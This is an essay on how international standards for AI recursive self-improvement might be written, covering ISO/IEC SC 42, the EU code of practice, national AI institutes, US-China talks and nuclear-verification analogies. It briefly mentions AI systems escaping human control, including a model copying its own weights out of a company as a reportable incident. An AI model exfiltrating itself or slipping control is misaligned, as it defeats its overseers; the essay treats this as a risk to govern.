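A committee that could write an international standard on recursive self-improvement already exists. In 2017, ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) set up a joint subcommittee on AI, SC 42. ISO names the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) as the subcommittee's secretariat. SC 42 works with organisations including the OECD, the European Commission and MLCommons, an industry group that develops AI benchmarks.

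iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42* counts 45 standards that the subcommittee has published, but none of them seems to cover RSI. ANSI's *What Is the AI Singularity?* describes the singularity as the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and can improve itself without people, and acknowledges that "no standard specifically addresses the singularity itself". Some existing documents come close enough that the subcommittee could extend them:

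| Document | What it covers | What a revision could add |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989 (2022) | AI terms and concepts | Agreed definitions of RSI and AI R&D automation |
| ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) | Guidance on managing AI risks | RSI as a risk that developers should assess |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | How an organisation manages its AI work | Records and approvals for research done by agents |
| ISO/IEC TS 8200 (2024) | Whether people can control automated AI systems | How people take back control of an automated experiment |

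BSI's *ART/1*, the page of the British committee that follows this work, listed 110 projects in progress in June 2026. The projects included ways to assess the reliability of AI systems, guidance on the risks of generative AI and a collection of examples of people and machines working in teams. These subjects overlap with the oversight of research agents but do not include AI that develops other AI.

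Getting RSI onto the programme would not be especially hard. SC 42 has started several projects from ideas raised at its workshops, according to its parent committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1. ISO puts each proposal to a three-month vote. A simple majority of the participating countries must approve it, and at least five must supply experts. Finding the experts may be harder than winning the majority, because few people outside the leading laboratories have tried to measure RSI.

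### Europe's late standards and its quick code

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have an AI committee, JTC 21, that writes the harmonised standards for the EU's AI Act. The European Commission requested the standards in 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, which the committee missed. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC agreed that a draft could go straight to publication, without a separate member vote on the final text, if national members approved it at the public enquiry stage. The EU has since postponed the legal duties that depend on these standards to December 2027 at the earliest, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026.

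These standards mostly concern high-risk uses of AI, such as sorting job applications. People already knew a good deal about these uses, and a law had set the committee a deadline. A committee on recursive self-improvement would have less knowledge to work with and probably no deadline.

The EU moved much faster when it used a different procedure. Independent experts began drafting its code of practice for general-purpose AI in autumn 2024, and the Commission published the code in July 2025. About a thousand participants commented on the drafts, but the experts decided what to change after each round, so they did not need to win a vote among national standards bodies.

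The code is also more relevant to RSI than anything from JTC 21. Developers of the most capable models have to assess the risk that people lose the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model. The code's list of possible sources of that risk includes self-improvement and AI that creates or improves other AI models on its own. These developers must define measurable levels of risk, explain which they would accept, and estimate when their models will reach the next level. They also have to report serious incidents, and must do so within five days if a model copies its own weights out of the company.

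But each company defines its own levels, a weakness the code shares with the companies' existing frameworks. The AI Act also mainly covers models that companies sell or offer in the EU. It might not cover a model that a laboratory used only for its own research, even though RSI would begin with such models.

Signing the code is voluntary, but developers must comply with the Act whether or not they sign. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models for breaking the Act, up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Following the code makes it easier for a company to show that it complies.

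### National institutes and industry groups

CAISI, the US body through which OpenAI wants the work to run, can publish guidance without a vote by other countries. So far it has done more testing than standard-setting. *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes OpenAI's work with CAISI and its British counterpart on frontier capabilities and on safeguards against biological misuse. In June, OpenAI asked Congress to make CAISI prioritise monitoring RSI, which suggests that such monitoring was not yet one of CAISI's main jobs.

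The network of national institutes that CAISI launched in 2024, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, works mainly on measurement. In its first joint exercise, American, British and Singaporean testers ran the same tests on one of Meta's Llama models, whose weights anyone could download, to find out how differences in method affected the results. The members could try a swap test in the same way. China is not a member, so the network's methods would not automatically have any influence there.

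The Frontier Model Forum is an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Its members agreed in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. They could use the same arrangement to compare figures on research automation and perhaps agree on how to count agent hours, though outsiders would not see the figures.

OpenAI also helped found the Appia Foundation, which plans to turn international standards and established frameworks into criteria that an assessor can check. Such criteria are useful because a company can follow a vague standard in many ways. But Appia would have no international standard on recursive self-improvement to work from. It could start from the companies' own thresholds, but it would first have to decide whether Anthropic's twofold threshold or OpenAI's fivefold one was the better model.

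OpenAI says evaluators should disclose five things about a test of a frontier model: which system they tested, the tools and software the model could use, how they tried to bring out its abilities, the resources available, and how they checked the results. None of this requires revealing a model's weights. A short international standard could require the same disclosures for any published claim about RSI.

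### How long ISO takes

ISO plans its projects on tracks of 18, 24 or 36 months, and starts the clock only when members have approved the project. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that the length of task AI can complete was doubling roughly every four months. If that continued, this is how far the models would move while a committee worked:

| Track | Doublings | Growth in time horizon | Publication if the first vote began in January 2027 |
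|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 4.5 | 23-fold | October 2028 |
| 24 months | 6 | 64-fold | April 2029 |
| 36 months | 9 | 512-fold | April 2030 |

At this rate, if models could do 40-hour tasks when a 36-month project began, they could do tasks of about 20,000 hours, or roughly ten years of a person's work, when it ended. This is not a forecast, because the trend may slow long before then. If the doubling time went back to about seven months, METR's average for 2019 to 2025, the growth over 36 months would be 35-fold instead of 512-fold. Even so, the committee would be writing rules for systems very different from the ones its members had used.

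This matters much more for some standards than for others. A definition of "fully autonomous RSI" should still apply after a 512-fold change, and so should a rule that a named person must approve certain experiments. But a list of tasks for measuring automation could be out of date before ISO published it, because the tasks that people still do would have changed.

The tracks differ mainly in drafting time, which is about two years on the 36-month track and about one year on the 24-month track. On both, ISO needs roughly another year to prepare and translate the draft, hold a ballot, deal with comments and publish the standard. A committee that started with a finished text would still have to wait most of that year.

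If pretraining research speeds up sharply in 2027, as Pachocki thought it might, even the 18-month track would finish too late to help laboratories prepare.

### Faster routes and what they give up

Members can save some time if they all agree. Under an older ISO planner, a draft can go straight to publication if every vote is in favour and the committee consents. This works best for uncontroversial standards, such as vocabularies. ISO's provisional documents need fewer votes than full standards and therefore carry less authority.

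Another route is to submit a text that some other organisation has already written. At the end of 2006, the industry body Ecma International submitted Office Open XML, Microsoft's format for documents and spreadsheets, under ISO and IEC's fast-track procedure. The specification ran to about 6,000 pages, and members had only months to study it. They voted it down in September 2007 and approved a revised version the following spring, after a five-day meeting on around a thousand comments. Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed, and ISO published the standard only in November 2008. The process took almost two years and left many people convinced that one company had written the rules.

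If OpenAI submitted its own definition of RSI this way, the definition would probably meet the same suspicion. A text that several laboratories and institutes had tried out would have a better chance of acceptance.

ISO intends each of its standards to represent "a worldwide consensus" and takes special measures to include the needs of developing countries. This process is slow, but it includes people whom faster groups leave out. Chinese experts take part in SC 42, but China is outside the network of institutes, and CAISI answers only to the US government. A standard that CAISI wrote in six months might be technically better than one from SC 42 and still have no effect on Chinese developers.

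The institutes could combine the two routes by publishing a method quickly, using it for a year, and then offering the corrected version to ISO, much as internet engineers tried out protocols before approving them. But the first version would apply to only some countries.

### Where governments stood in December 2026

The broadest request for common standards came from a group of governments that did not include the United States or China. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland on 21 September, called for common standards, shared reports of serious incidents, and mandatory tests before companies release models. Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries joined the call, according to the Finnish president's announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026).

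They also asked UN members to explore an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The statement does not mention RSI or suggest who would choose the thresholds. Five of the ten countries whose institutes OpenAI wanted to build on had signed at the launch: Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya and Singapore. France, India, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom had not, though the statement remained open for endorsement.

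SBS's *20개국 "AI를 인간 통제하에" 선언…양대산맥 미·중은 빠져*, which relays a report by Politico, reports that the leaders did not ask for slower development. President Alexander Stubb of Finland preferred a new UN body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, but wanted to keep other options open so that nobody would reject the idea merely because it involved the UN. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, hoped the G7 or the G20 would take up the issue because they are smaller and more focused.

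Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, briefed the UN Security Council on the subject on 23 September, according to the Associated Press. The briefing committed nobody to anything, but it let the two companies directly warn the governments that would have to enforce a treaty.

Six days later, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord at the White House. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police", with internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the companies. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. An auditor could still be useful, for example by checking how a company calculates the share of research that AI leads.

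### The talks between the United States and China

The United States and China agreed in September to hold a regular dialogue about AI and open a channel for reporting incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House as announcing a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and China's State Council as announcing an "AI Dialogue". Both names refer to the same technology, but they differ because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence". The difference is harmless in a press release, but it would cause trouble in a text that required action when a system became superintelligent.

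Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the dialogue was to meet by November. On 10 November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described aims for it that are close to the purpose of a measurement standard. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as hoping to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

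Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, while Xi wanted the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control. China's account of the meeting describes no specific mechanism for doing so. Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

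The military principle covers how governments use AI, so it would not limit what a laboratory's agents do to the next model. But it shows that the two leaders can agree on a rule without a numerical threshold.

The talks took place during a dispute over computer chips. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that Washington had tightened its controls on China's access to AI technology days earlier, and that China threatened countermeasures. George Chen, a consultant quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, thought the two sides might prefer to start with easier subjects such as farm trade. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) said politics in Washington could also strain the relationship. The presidents expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami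 in December.

In July, Xi called for shared technical standards for AI. Trump rejected global regulation, but a voluntary standard would not be regulation. OpenAI insists that its standards would not be licences, which is compatible with both positions. The two governments might agree on a test method, but they seem very unlikely to agree to a shared limit on self-improvement under their present leaders.

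### Checking a rival's figures

A company can follow a national standard if its own government trusts the auditor. For a standard between rival countries, each side also has to believe the other's figures without learning how to copy the other's models.

Nuclear scientists have worked on a similar problem. An inspector who wants to confirm that a container holds a warhead can measure its radiation, but the measurements could reveal the warhead's design. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA developed instruments with an "information barrier" that kept the measurement inside the machine and showed the inspector only a red or green light. The governments never put the system into use. One difficulty was that each side had to be sure the other had not tampered with the machine.

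An independent body could check log-perplexity in a similar way. A company would load its base model into a sealed computer, the body would load a secret test text, and the computer would release only the score, so neither would see what the other had loaded. But the company could load last year's model, so the body would need a way to confirm that the model in the sealed computer was the one the company's researchers were using.

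In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training, so that inspectors could pick chips at random and check whether the snapshots matched the training runs the company had declared. If 1% of the chips were doing undeclared work, a random sample of about 300 would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. This calculation assumes that the inspectors know where all the chips are, so it does not cover chips in a secret data centre.

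A claim about RSI would be harder still to check. Inspectors can learn from chips how much computing a training run used, but not whether a person or an AI agent thought of the method. To confirm that AI had made research only 1.5 times as fast, they would need the kind of access that METR had at Anthropic. Anthropic redacted even METR's report, so it is hard to imagine the company showing the same evidence to Chinese inspectors, or a Chinese laboratory showing its own to Americans.

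At present, hardly any figure is both easy to verify and informative about RSI. The number of chips a laboratory has is among the easiest to verify, and the speed-up from AI, which is more informative, is among the hardest. Incidents are in between, because the victim of a break-in can often confirm that it happened.

### Acting on a breach

Someone also has to respond when a country or company breaks the standard. The institution described in the September call would "convene states" when a model crossed a threshold, but the meeting might not lead to action.

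Stubb's comparison with the IAEA shows the difficulty of enforcement. When IAEA inspectors find that a country has broken its commitments, the agency's board can refer the case to the UN Security Council. The United States and China, which have the most advanced AI laboratories, can both veto the Council's decisions, so an AI agency that relied on the Council could act against almost any country except those two.

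Countries can use trade to put pressure on others without needing a vote in the Council. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside it, so a manufacturer lost customers if its government refused to join. A group of countries could similarly refuse to buy AI services from laboratories that did not report under a common standard. That might well influence companies that depend on exports, but it would have less effect where a government wanted a model for its own use.

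National governments would probably handle most breaches, as they do in aviation, where each country suspends its own airlines. The European Union could fine a company under the AI Act. The United States has no equivalent penalty for breaching the White House accord, so a laboratory there could currently cross a shared threshold and face nothing worse than bad publicity.

### Agreeing on measurement before limits

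The history of nuclear testing supports agreeing on measurement first. In 1976, before governments had agreed to ban underground nuclear explosions, a UN disarmament conference set up a group of seismologists from both sides of the Cold War to work out how countries could share the recordings that reveal them. The group ran trial exchanges of data for years, and its work became the basis of the monitoring system for the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests. The treaty has not entered into force, but the monitoring system has detected North Korea's tests.

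Nuclear testing shows the trouble with agreeing on a limit before anyone can measure it reliably. In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear weapons tests to 150 kilotons. American estimates of Soviet explosions were uncertain by a factor of about two, so a test at the limit could look like one of 300 kilotons. The rock under the main Soviet test site also carried seismic waves better than the rock in Nevada, which made Soviet explosions seem larger than they were. For years, American officials accused the Soviet Union of probable violations. In 1988, scientists from each country measured an explosion at the other's test site, and the treaty took effect in 1990.

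A limit on recursive self-improvement could easily produce the same kind of dispute. METR's estimate for Anthropic had a margin of error of about the same size, even though METR was inside the company. If two governments agreed that no laboratory should more than double its speed, each could sincerely believe the other was cheating.

Seismologists could detect an explosion in Kazakhstan with instruments in Norway, but a laboratory's AI research can speed up without producing any signal that reaches another country. States would have to report the figures themselves, and they may refuse if they expect those figures to bind them later. The leading country has the most to lose from reporting. If it reports fast progress, its rivals will ask for limits and work harder to steal its methods, and they may not believe a report of slow progress. Trump has said he is reluctant to add guardrails because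 he wants to preserve America's lead.

States sometimes disclose secrets because they fear what a rival will assume. If China wrongly believed that an American laboratory was close to fully autonomous recursive self-improvement, it might rush its own work or try to sabotage the laboratory. The United States would then have a reason to prove that the laboratory was further away than China thought. Cold War governments accepted inspectors at their missile bases for similar reasons, although they took decades to agree to it.

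The objection therefore applies strongly to sharing figures on speed, but much less to sharing methods. American and Chinese testers could each run the same swap test on a small model whose weights anyone can download, then compare results. Neither side would reveal a secret, and if their results differed, they would learn what the method failed to specify. They could do this within months through their existing dialogue. Neither government would learn how fast the other's laboratories were moving, but without this comparison they would have no way to understand such a figure if they were given one.
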